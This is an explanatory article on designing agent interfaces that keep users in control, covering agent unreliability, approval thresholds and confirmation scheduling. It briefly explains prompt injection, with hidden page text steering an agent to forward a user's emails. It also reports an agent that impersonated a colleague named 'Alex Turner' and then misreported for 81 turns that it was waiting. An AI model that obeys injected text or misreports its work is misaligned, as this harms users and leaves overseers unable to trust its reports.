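# Designing interfaces for unpredictable AI agents: keeping users in control without losing the time saved

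## Why agents are hard to predict, and what agency and efficiency mean

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions in software, such as clicking, running commands or sending messages. A computer-use agent does this through the same screens, browser and files as a person. Early commercial examples were OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use tool that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Researchers had long before made programs that could operate an interface on command, but only within a fixed set of actions. Current agents take instructions in ordinary, often vague language, which gives them more discretion over how to do the work, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Users delegate to save time, but they give up some ability to foresee what will happen. Interface design can restore some of their control, though the time they spend using it reduces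 the time saved.

An ordinary request to an agent might be, "Book me a hotel in Leeds for Thursday's meeting, under £120, and email the confirmation to Priya." This would take a person perhaps 15 minutes by hand. An agent could do it in several ways, some of them wrong.

### Where the booking can vary

The request leaves a lot out. The user may want the night before the meeting or the night after it. There may be two Priyas in the address book, and the user may hate non-refundable rates but not have thought to say so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can respond: it can ask, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on as if nothing were missing. In the last case, the user gets no hint that there was a choice.

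*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such gaps. The researchers wrote 48 fully specified tasks, then made six versions of each in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop), for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment supplied no reply. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended limits fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall is built into the test, since the evaluators held agents to restrictions that nobody had told them about, but users also leave out restrictions that matter to them. The traveller who forgot to rule out non-refundable rates gets a confirmed booking and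 no sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would rescue unfinished work but would not prevent most of the constraint violations.

Even when a request is complete, an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt each task ten times in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. The researchers also removed random sampling, a possible cause of this variation, from three smaller models. Two became more consistent and one became less so. Spelling out what counted as success helped more, raising the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three from 45% to 58%.

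Agents seem to vary more from run to run on long tasks than on small ones. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested small interface tasks and found that overall pass rates moved by at most 1.4% between two runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an office workflow spanning several applications and 0.10 on another. Long tasks involve more decisions, so an early divergence has more room to grow, and they are also the tasks people would most like to hand over. The models tested are no longer the newest, and later ones may well be steadier, but the pattern across kinds of task will probably outlast the exact numbers.

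The hotel's website varies too. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists A/B tests, translated pages, pop-ups and slow connections among the harmless differences that can disrupt a browser agent. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 42 such disturbances to web and phone tasks and ran seven agents with and without them, six on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%. Timing problems, such as delays and interruptions, caused about twice as much loss as changes in appearance. Even when an agent succeeded under both conditions, it took different routes, and turning one into the other needed about eight edits for every ten steps. Some of that difference is presumably ordinary variation between runs, but a user who has watched one booking go well still knows less about the next one than it seems.

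Redesigns cause the same problem more slowly. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions from different eras of web design, keeping the tasks and data fixed. They found that agents working from screenshots were especially vulnerable to the changes.

Text written by strangers also makes agents hard to predict. A hotel listing might contain a line, invisible to a person, that tells the agent to forward the user's emails. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks in which the agent treats content on a page as an instruction from its user. Fortune (2025) describes researchers steering the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, and quotes OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic, while announcing better resistance in Claude Opus 4.5, warned that "every webpage an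 agent visits is a potential vector for attack". An average failure rate on a benchmark is a poor guide to this risk because the attacker can keep trying new wording.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of current models. In general, the chance is pᴺ for N steps with reliability p per step. Even at 99% per step, it drops below one half at 69 steps.

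The assumption of independence fails in real runs, because one mistake can cause others and an agent can also notice a mistake and recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to illustrate how much recovery can help. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing the error, about six in ten are. The parameters are invented, but repairing errors also helps in real runs, and one way to do it is to have a person who can see the work and correct it.

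The same researchers looked at 95 failures of systems made of several cooperating agents. The original mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Another AI model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents fail, so these figures describe only how failures unfold. In one example they discuss, from a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

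Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is roughly constant, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026 he revised this view and concluded that the risk probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why the usual data cannot settle the question. When easy and hard tasks are pooled, the hard ones fail early. The tasks that remain are mostly easy, so the pooled failure rate falls even if the risk within each task never changes. Designers should therefore be cautious about assuming that an agent halfway through the booking is safe to leave alone.

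### User agency

User agency here means the user's ability to set the goal, understand what is happening, and change, stop or reverse it. The term needs defining because research on human-computer interaction often uses "agency" as an umbrella for rather different ideas, as Bennett and colleagues found in *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023).

The number of approvals is a poor measure of a user's agency. A booking agent might show a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before each of its 20 clicks. The user says yes 20 times and has probably stopped reading by the tenth. Another agent might work alone until the payment page, then show the hotel, the dates, the total and the word "non-refundable", with a way to change any of them. The second user gives only one approval but has far more say over the result.

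Two other sources support the distinction, more by argument than by experiment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests to verify may start approving by habit and can end up with only nominal authority over decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch errors in the lower-level details. It adds that if the agent asks only after an irreversible step, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

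Few approvals can also mean little agency, if the user never had a chance to object. People also want more than a veto. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work to hand over, how closely to stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. For example, someone who likes choosing hotels misses out on that enjoyment when an agent does it, even if the agent chooses well.

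### Net time saved

The efficiency side needs an equally plain definition:

**Net time saved = time by hand − (instructing + supervising + checking + repairing)**

All the terms are the user's own minutes. The agent's running time costs nothing if the user is doing something else.

Suppose the Leeds booking takes 15 minutes by hand. With an agent, writing the request and checking the confirmation take 2 minutes each. One booking in five goes wrong and takes 15 minutes to fix, which adds an average of 3 minutes per booking. A user who leaves the agent alone saves 15 − (2 + 0 + 2 + 3) = 8 minutes. If the agent runs for 8 minutes and the user watches throughout, the user saves 15 − (2 + 8 + 2 + 3) = 0 minutes. Watching might catch mistakes early, but even if it cut the average repair to 1 minute, the user would save only 2 minutes after watching for 8. These numbers are made up, but watching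 can easily be slow. In *ComponentBench*, successful agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as the typical person. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely meant becoming "more of a maintainer of AI".

A more accurate agent does not necessarily need less supervision. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Developers rarely publish that kind of figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes them for mostly measuring speed, accuracy and throughput and treating oversight as a separate matter. The formula also leaves out harm that can't be measured in minutes, which an email to the wrong Priya may cause.

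### Before, during and after the work

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) mapped the choices open to a designer. They reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and interviewed eight practitioners. They then had 20 people book rentals and shop through a chat window in which a researcher posed as the agent. Their design space has 21 subcategories in four groups: the user's query, the explanation of what the agent is doing, user control, and the user's expectations. Re-sorting the subcategories by when the user can act helps with the question of agency.

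Before the agent starts work, an interface can resolve ambiguities, limit which applications and data the agent can access, and show a plan for the user to edit. If the plan has the hotel on Thursday night and the user wants Wednesday, the user can correct it in seconds. A plan cannot cover what the agent has not yet encountered, such as a sold-out hotel.

While the agent works, the interface can show each action, preview the next one, and let the user pause, stop, demonstrate a step or take over the browser. It can also require permission before high-impact actions such as payment. These controls let the user respond to surprises as they happen, and they are the ones that take up the user's attention.

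Afterwards, the user needs a history of what the agent did, a way to find errors, and a way to undo the agent's actions. Often the user can undo only some of them, such as by cancelling a refundable room, but can't take back an email the agent has sent.

Developers who work with software agents seem to have arrived at much the same division. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes them setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. However, the design space of Liang and colleagues only lists things to consider, with no evidence about which controls are worth the time they take.

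### Levels of automation

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, running from a person doing everything to a computer acting without the person. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model that covers types as well as levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) outlines this history. Sheridan also described how the person's job changes as automation grows, from operating the machine moment by moment to supervising it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to agents but cautions that Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth. An agent's choice of hotel, for example, can't be checked with an instrument the way a submersible's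 depth can.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, replace the ten levels with five roles for the user. Applied to the booking, they look like this:

| Role | What the user does | The Leeds booking |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The user searches; the agent summarises reviews on request |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The user picks the area while the agent compares prices |
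| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks whether price or location matters more |
| Approver | Responds to blockers and consequential actions only | The user confirms the payment |
| Observer | Watches a log, with an emergency off-switch | The user reads the confirmation |

The main claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. In the paper's framework, the user acts as a collaborator with OpenAI's Operator and as an approver with the coding agent Devin.

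One label per agent is rather coarse, because the user of a booking agent might sensibly be an observer while it searches, a consultant when two hotels are about equally good, and an approver at the payment page. The approver role also works only if the agent stops at the right moments, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

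## LookOut: a rule for when software should act, ask or do nothing

Researchers studied when software should stop for approval long before agents like Operator existed. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut could open the calendar unprompted, ask first, or do nothing, and Horvitz gave a formula for choosing among the three. He presented the design as a way to get past a dispute over whether software should take the initiative at all.

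### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), which publishes excerpts from the debates, is still a good guide to what each side wanted.

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once, and can reverse each small step, as when they drag a file into a folder. He showed a plot of how long each of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland had waited for a decision on treatment. Unexpected lines in the plot turned out to be groups arrested in drug raids on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person might spot that way.

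More fundamentally, he argued that people can take responsibility for a result when they can predict what a control will do. He said they tend to switch off automatic systems they can't predict, as operators had done in cockpits and nuclear control rooms. According to the press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, his side thought most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

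Maes replied that direct manipulation suited an older kind of computer, where nothing moved unless the user moved it. The web changed constantly and had no overall order, and people were using computers for more and more tasks. She argued that overloaded users would eventually have to delegate. With Kasbah, a system from her laboratory, the owner of a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. She rejected the claim that better interfaces would make agents unnecessary, saying that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't want to fix it.

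Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent, bypass it and take control. Shneiderman, in turn, accepted adaptive algorithms in the underlying software, provided that the part the user sees stays predictable. When an audience member asked about medical and cockpit systems, Maes said that she expected agents to make mistakes, so she had chosen problems where an error, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm. An agent that can pay for a hotel room can make more serious mistakes.

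### How LookOut worked

Horvitz's alternative was mixed-initiative design, in which either the person or the software can start a task and the two can refine it together. When a user opened a message such as "Could we meet tomorrow afternoon?", LookOut first estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

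If the probability was high enough, LookOut worked out the date, counting "tomorrow" from the day the sender wrote. It then opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save. If the probability was moderate, it first asked whether the user wanted this. If the probability was low, it did nothing unless the user clicked an icon to start it.

LookOut also had to choose when to make its offer. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. Users waited longer on longer messages, following an S-shaped curve that levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut delayed its offers to match, and it could learn a particular user's timing. A question that the user ignored disappeared after an interval that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

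Several of Horvitz's twelve principles give users control without adding approval steps. Designers should let people start and stop a service directly, make wrong guesses easy to dismiss, and let people correct a result instead of starting over. Software should also do less when it is less certain. When LookOut could not identify a particular day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Users could also choose a manual mode. LookOut then showed a check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and hovering over the icon showed what it would have done. A cautious user could review its guesses for a few weeks before letting it act on them.

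Horvitz does not report testing how much time LookOut saved or how often people accepted its offers, so the paper is better evidence that such a system can be built than that people benefit from it.

### Deriving the thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, since the software can act or not act and the user may or may not want it to. Only two differences between those utilities affect the choice. *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action compared with no action, and *C* is what the user loses from an unwanted one. The expected gain from acting is

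*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

and doing nothing gains zero. The software should therefore act when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If opening the calendar saves 30 seconds and closing an unwanted calendar takes 10, the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. Doctors have a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm.

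Now let the software ask a question that takes the user *d* seconds to deal with, and assume that the user always answers correctly. The user pays *d* every time but gets only the wanted actions, so the expected gain from asking is *pB* − *d*. Comparing this with each alternative gives two thresholds:

- Asking beats doing nothing when *p* > *d*/*B*.
- Asking beats acting when (1 − *p*)*C* > *d*, or *p* < 1 − *d*/*C*.

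In this illustrative example, *B* is 30 seconds and *d* is 5 seconds. An unwanted action might waste 10 seconds if it only opens a window, or 600 seconds if it sends an invitation to the wrong people and the user has to write to them all.

| Best choice | An unwanted action costs 10 seconds | An unwanted action costs 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | *p* below 0.17 | *p* below 0.17 |
| Ask | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.17 to about 0.99 |
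| Act | Above 0.50 | Above about 0.99 |

At *p* = 0.9, asking first gains an average of 22 seconds for either action. Without asking, opening the window gains an average of 26 seconds, but sending the invitation loses 33. The lower threshold is the same in both columns because a user who is asked can refuse the action, however harmful it would have been.

Asking can be worthwhile only if *d* is less than *BC*/(*B* + *C*), which is 7.5 seconds for the window and about 29 seconds for the invitation. If a prompt about opening the calendar takes eight seconds to read and answer, the software should either open the calendar or do nothing.

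The formula also shows how Shneiderman's concerns affect the delegation Maes wanted. Reversible actions have a low *C*. If an undo button cuts the time lost to a mistake from 600 seconds to 10, the threshold for acting falls from about 0.99 to 0.50, even if the software's guesses don't improve. LookOut's draft appointments worked similarly, since the user could change or discard them before saving. The losses in the formula also vary with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less so when there is plenty of room on the screen.

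All of this concerns a single decision, and spacing several checks through a long task needs a different calculation.

### The Office Assistant

Clippy, Microsoft's best-known attempt at unrequested help, used a much cruder trigger than LookOut. It was an animated paperclip, the default character of the Office Assistant introduced in Office 97. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that it offered help with writing a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name, then pressed return. He calls this "really the mistake". Users who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which they did not need.

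The trigger estimated the wrong probability. Someone who types "Dear Priya" is almost certainly writing a letter, but *p* in the formula is the much lower probability that they want help with it.

In his account of the *Lumiere Project*, the research behind parts of the Assistant, Horvitz describes a more careful prototype, which estimated whether the user would welcome an interruption. Its help window closed by itself if ignored, and a slider let users choose "bother me less" or "bother me more". The Office team used the research to interpret users' requests for help but relied on simple rules to decide when the Assistant should pop up with tips. Horvitz says he and his colleagues had worried that this would distract people. Sinofsky disputes that using more of the research would have saved the feature, saying Office had too many commands for the prediction methods of the time.

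The trigger was probably only part of the problem. In the Stanford thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz found that an assistant's appearance, manners and labelling also affected how people responded to it. Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP.

### Whether the probabilities and costs are good enough

The thresholds only work if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that users want the action in about 80% of the cases where the software estimates 0.8. Calibration can fail when the training data doesn't match real use. Half of LookOut's initial training examples concerned scheduling. If only one in ten messages in a real inbox did, a classifier that still assumed an even split would assign 0.8 to messages whose true probability was about 0.31. If an error wasted 10 seconds of the user's time, LookOut would then open the calendar when it should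 have asked.

LookOut partly remedied this by continuing to learn from the user's email. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut recorded that message as relevant, even if it had not offered to help. Many systems lack this kind of evidence. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without being asked, points out that software can detect when people reject its bad suggestions but often cannot detect when it should have offered help and didn't.

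Calibration matters most when mistakes do the most harm. Suppose an agent estimates *p* = 0.995 for the invitation, so it acts without asking and expects to save the user about 27 seconds. If the true value is 0.95, acting loses an average of 1.5 seconds, while asking would have saved 23.5. Checking the estimate takes a lot of data, because an agent that gets one action in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a mistake. Few people send enough invitations to test an agent that way.

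Language models can apply the rule to more open-ended questions than LookOut's. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might mean, imagine the possible answers to a question, and ask only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeded a penalty for asking. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and compared it with methods such as asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the penalties and rewards themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An agent working for a real person would have to learn or estimate those values.

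Later results are less favourable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had a budget of interruptions with an adapted value-of-information method on three models, including GPT-6 Astra. For the same expected burden on the user, the budgeted agents earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points, depending on the threshold. The adapted method measured how much a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation and ignored how much harm a misunderstanding would do, so this is not a direct test of Dong and colleagues' approach. A budget may also be easier for users to set, since most people could say they want at most three questions about a hotel booking, but few could put a number on how much each question would bother them.

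*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) identifies another difficulty. Its method predicts the success, cost and risk of a serious error for each possible action, then picks the action with the highest combined score. Even fairly accurate predictions can rank actions wrongly when their scores are close. A wrong ranking does little harm near a threshold, where the options are worth about the same if the stated costs are right.

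Users' answers can be wrong too. Medical researchers allow for similar errors in diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that adding a test splits the single treatment threshold into two, whose positions depend on the test's accuracy. Answers are also unreliable when users have approval fatigue, meaning they have seen so many prompts that they approve them unread. Suppose a user approves one in ten of the invitations they would have refused had they read the prompt. Asking then carries some risk of the 600-second mistake, and the threshold above which asking is better than doing nothing rises from 0.17 to 0.72. An agent that asks a distracted user even when they are unlikely to want the action can therefore do more harm than one that does nothing.

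### The user's wish to decide

The formula treats a question only as a burden on the user, justified when it avoids a worse one. But some people would rather make a choice themselves even when the software would have chosen correctly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support user agency, comes closer to reflecting this preference. It generally counts a clarifying question as support for agency, but deducts four points out of ten if the question misses the most important gap in the request.

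Horvitz's framework can include this preference if somebody gives it a value. Suppose losing the chance to decide is as bad for the user as losing *v* seconds. Asking is then better than acting whenever (1 − *p*)*C* + *v* is greater than *d*. If the question takes five seconds and the user values the choice at six, the software should never act without asking, however sure it is. But it will act without asking this user once it is confident enough if the designer sets *v* to zero.

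So it matters a great deal who sets the numbers. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Setting thresholds is simpler, but a user who picks 0.9 for every kind of action has implicitly assumed that an error is worse than a question by the same ratio each time. Djulbegovic and colleagues note a similar problem in medicine, where the original threshold model left out the decision-maker's own values. They add a term for patients who weigh the harms of treatment differently from its benefits.

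Tang and colleagues argue that permission should limit what an agent may do rather than be one factor in the calculation, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty for acting without it. In their framework, the agent first rules out actions that the user has not authorised or that carry too high a risk of severe harm, and only then compares the rest. Only explicit consent changes the record of what the user has authorised, so accepting 50 suggestions in a row does not authorise the next one.

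A traveller could use such a limit to make an agent ask before every payment. If the agent were 99.9% sure of the booking and a mistake would waste 600 seconds, asking would take an average of 4.4 seconds more of the traveller's time than letting it pay. That is a small delay for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. The traveller would still have to think of setting the limit and then read each question.

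## Confirmation scheduling: how often an agent should check in

LookOut's thresholds deal with one action at a time. In a 20-step hotel booking, the value of a check at step 8 also depends on when the user last looked and how much work an undetected mistake would spoil. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated this as a scheduling problem, asking at which steps an agent should stop for confirmation to finish the whole task correctly in the least time.

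### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

The researchers started by watching eight people supervise three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks included planning a trip, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game. Participants checked every step of the first task, then only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

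Most participants handled mistakes the same way. They compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they read the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix it (correction), then waited while it redid that step and the later ones (redoing). Diagnosis could be awkward because the agent's list of actions often didn't match what it had done. In one case, the list read "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

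There were exceptions. A participant who knew Overcooked well skipped the cooking phase and looked for the mistake in the serving phase. Some people preferred to fix small mistakes in the finished file themselves. When an agent picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, it was hard to say whether this was a mistake.

### The model

Zhou and colleagues modeled this cycle to calculate a confirmation schedule. The calculation uses the probability that the agent gets each step right, and the seconds it takes to confirm a result, inspect one step during diagnosis and redo a step. Correction time doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

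Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time still to spend is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnosis of steps *i* + 1 to *m* + redoing steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could occur, and *V* is the expected remaining time from a given step under the best schedule. A longer gap between checks means fewer confirmations, but more steps to search and redo after an error.

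A dynamic programming algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check. For each earlier step, it compares the possible places for the next check, using the results it has already computed for later steps. Each step can have its own probability of error, so the algorithm can put more checks where the agent is less reliable. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm has to run again.

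The model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong, that an early error spoils the later work, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps when looking for an error. It also assumes that users will notice if a result they check is wrong.

### A worked example

A simplified example shows the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent redoing work. An agent performs 12 steps of 20 seconds each, with a 5% chance of error at each step. A check takes 8 seconds and always catches an error, after which the agent redoes every step since the previous check.

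If the agent checks in every *k* steps, one attempt at a block of steps takes 20*k* + 8 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.95ᵏ. On average it needs 1/0.95ᵏ attempts, and there are 12/*k* blocks, so

**Expected time = (12/*k*) × (20*k* + 8) / 0.95ᵏ**

| Steps between checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 354 seconds |
| 2 | 319 seconds |
| 3 | 317 seconds |
| 4 | 324 seconds |
| 6 | 348 seconds |
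| 12 (end only) | 459 seconds |

Checking in every three steps is best, but any interval from two to four steps is nearly as good, so a designer who guesses the error rate slightly wrong will probably not lose much.

The best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of the check time divided by the product of the step time and the error rate. Here that is √(8 / (20 × 0.05)), or about 2.8 steps. Because of the square root, the agent's error rate has to fall to a quarter before the user should check half as often. The schedule also matters less when agents make fewer errors, at least for tasks this short. With a 1% error rate, the best schedule checks every six steps and takes 272 seconds, only 8 seconds less than checking once at the end.

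The length of a check matters as well. If the user is doing other work and needs 60 seconds to look at the agent's work and return to their own, checking every six steps is again best at the original error rate. The expected time is then 490 seconds, compared with 555 for a single check at the end and 1,011 for checking every step.

### Missed errors and steps that can't be undone

If the user misses one error in five and those errors are never caught later, the expected completion time with checks every three steps falls from 317 to 307 seconds, because the agent redoes less work. But 12% of runs finish with an error, which completion time alone doesn't reflect.

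Extra checks help little. Checking every step leaves 12% of runs wrong, the same as checking every three steps, and checking only at the end leaves 15%. These figures assume that the user is equally attentive on every schedule, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. If being asked after every step led the user to miss half the errors instead of a fifth, 27% of runs would finish wrong, more than on the three-step schedule, despite three times as many checks.

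Steps that can't be undone need an extra check just before they run. Suppose step 9 sends the hotel confirmation to Priya. On the three-step schedule, the user looks after step 9, when the email has already gone. There is a 14% chance that the agent got step 7, 8 or 9 wrong on its first attempt. If a wrong email takes 600 seconds to sort out, the expected loss is about 86 seconds, which easily justifies another 8-second check. That check has to show the recipient and the text, because otherwise it covers steps 7 and 8 but not the sending itself.

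Zhou and colleagues' model includes the time the agent needs to recover, but not losses such as a rebooking fee or the embarrassment of writing to the wrong person. The researchers recommend compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is supposed to be.

### The evaluation

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent, whose speed and mistakes were fixed in advance. The tasks were shopping, image editing and Overcooked, with 8 to 16 steps each. For the model's inputs, they timed confirmation and diagnosis in a pilot study and took the agent's accuracy per step from trial runs (87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked).

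Each participant did all three types of task under both schedules. For each type, the error came at the same point (early, middle or late) in both trials. A seventh trial had no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

Average completion time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was largest for shopping (17.4%) and smallest for image editing (7.5%). Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. Each confirmation also took 38% less time because people had fewer recent steps to think about. The worked example does not include this saving.

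Almost all the benefit of intermediate checks came from catching early errors. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. An agent that gets 91% of steps right will complete a 12-step task without a mistake about a third of the time, and in those runs extra checks only add time. The study is good evidence for checking before the end, but it had no condition with evenly spaced checks, so it can't show that the algorithm's placement works better than asking every few steps.

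The experiment counted all of the agent's execution time, which was 78% of completion time, as time the user spent. Diagnosis fell by 17%, or only about 4 seconds, so nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must have come from the agent redoing less work. A user who answered emails while the agent worked would gain little from that. In the worked example, checking every three steps takes 37 seconds of the user's attention, compared with 15 for checking once at the end, before counting any time spent finding the error. Whether frequent checks save time on net therefore depends on how much diagnosis and repair they avoid, and on whether the user needs the result soon.

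When an agent runs in the background, it may be better for it to check in at signs of trouble than on a schedule. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to compare screenshots from before and after each action and count consecutive errors. A small window on the user's screen turned yellow after more than three errors, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, when the agent paused. In a test, 30 people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better across the two tasks with these signals than with written updates, and the signals did not disrupt the arithmetic. This approach should work well when an agent is stuck, but it might never alert the user to an agent that books the wrong night without getting stuck.

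### Morae: pausing so that the user can choose

An agent should sometimes pause even when it has made no mistake. If three hotels in Leeds meet every condition in the request, any of them is a correct answer, so the model of Zhou and colleagues would not schedule a pause, but the user may still care which one they get.

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who often can't glance at a page to see what an agent has passed over. They first gave four participants a browser agent for a week and collected 638 requests. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours shared the lowest price, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others.

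In 182 of the 484 tasks the agent reported completing, the user had left out a preference or several options fitted the request, and the agent carried on without asking. The researchers went over a selection of tasks with the participants. In 95% of the cases where the agent had failed to ask, the participants had not realised there was a choice, so a stop button would not have helped them.

The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses for such choices. It goes through three stages at each step:

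1. It carries out any action needed to reveal the choice, such as sorting the drinks by price.
2. It generates and answers questions about possible ambiguity, such as whether several products match or the request omits a required field.
3. If there is an ambiguity, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to make an informed decision. If so, it pauses and creates a small form with the options. If not, it gathers more information. If there is no ambiguity, it continues.

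The first stage prevents many useless questions. An agent that asked about flavours before sorting by price would offer the user drinks that the sorting would have ruled out.

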